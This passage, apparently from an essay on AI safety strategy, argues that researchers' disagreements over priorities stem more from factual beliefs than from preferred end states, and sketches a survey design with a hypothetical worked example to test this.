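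In these three disputes, beliefs about facts explain more of the disagreement than preferences between end states do. But the disputes are between prominent people who argue in public, and may not be typical of the field. No survey of AI safety researchers seems to have asked the same people which end state they want, how likely they think it is, and what work they would put first. Surveys about the chance of catastrophe are no substitute, since two people can agree on the risk and want opposite treaties. One of Plan A's authors has described a survey in preparation about how much the odds of solving alignment would improve with extra years. It would help with one of the disputed facts, but wouldn't show how people choose their priorities.

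A better survey could apply the test directly by asking researchers to rank several kinds of work, then rank them again while assuming a particular success story. Suppose 60% of pairs of researchers choose different top priorities at first, and 45% still do when everyone assumes a slowdown. Assuming the same story would then have removed a quarter of the disagreement. The survey would need to repeat the question with other stories, because people who agree about how to run a slowdown may have very different ideas about how to use a halt. It should also ask when each person chose their current job and when they settled on their success story.
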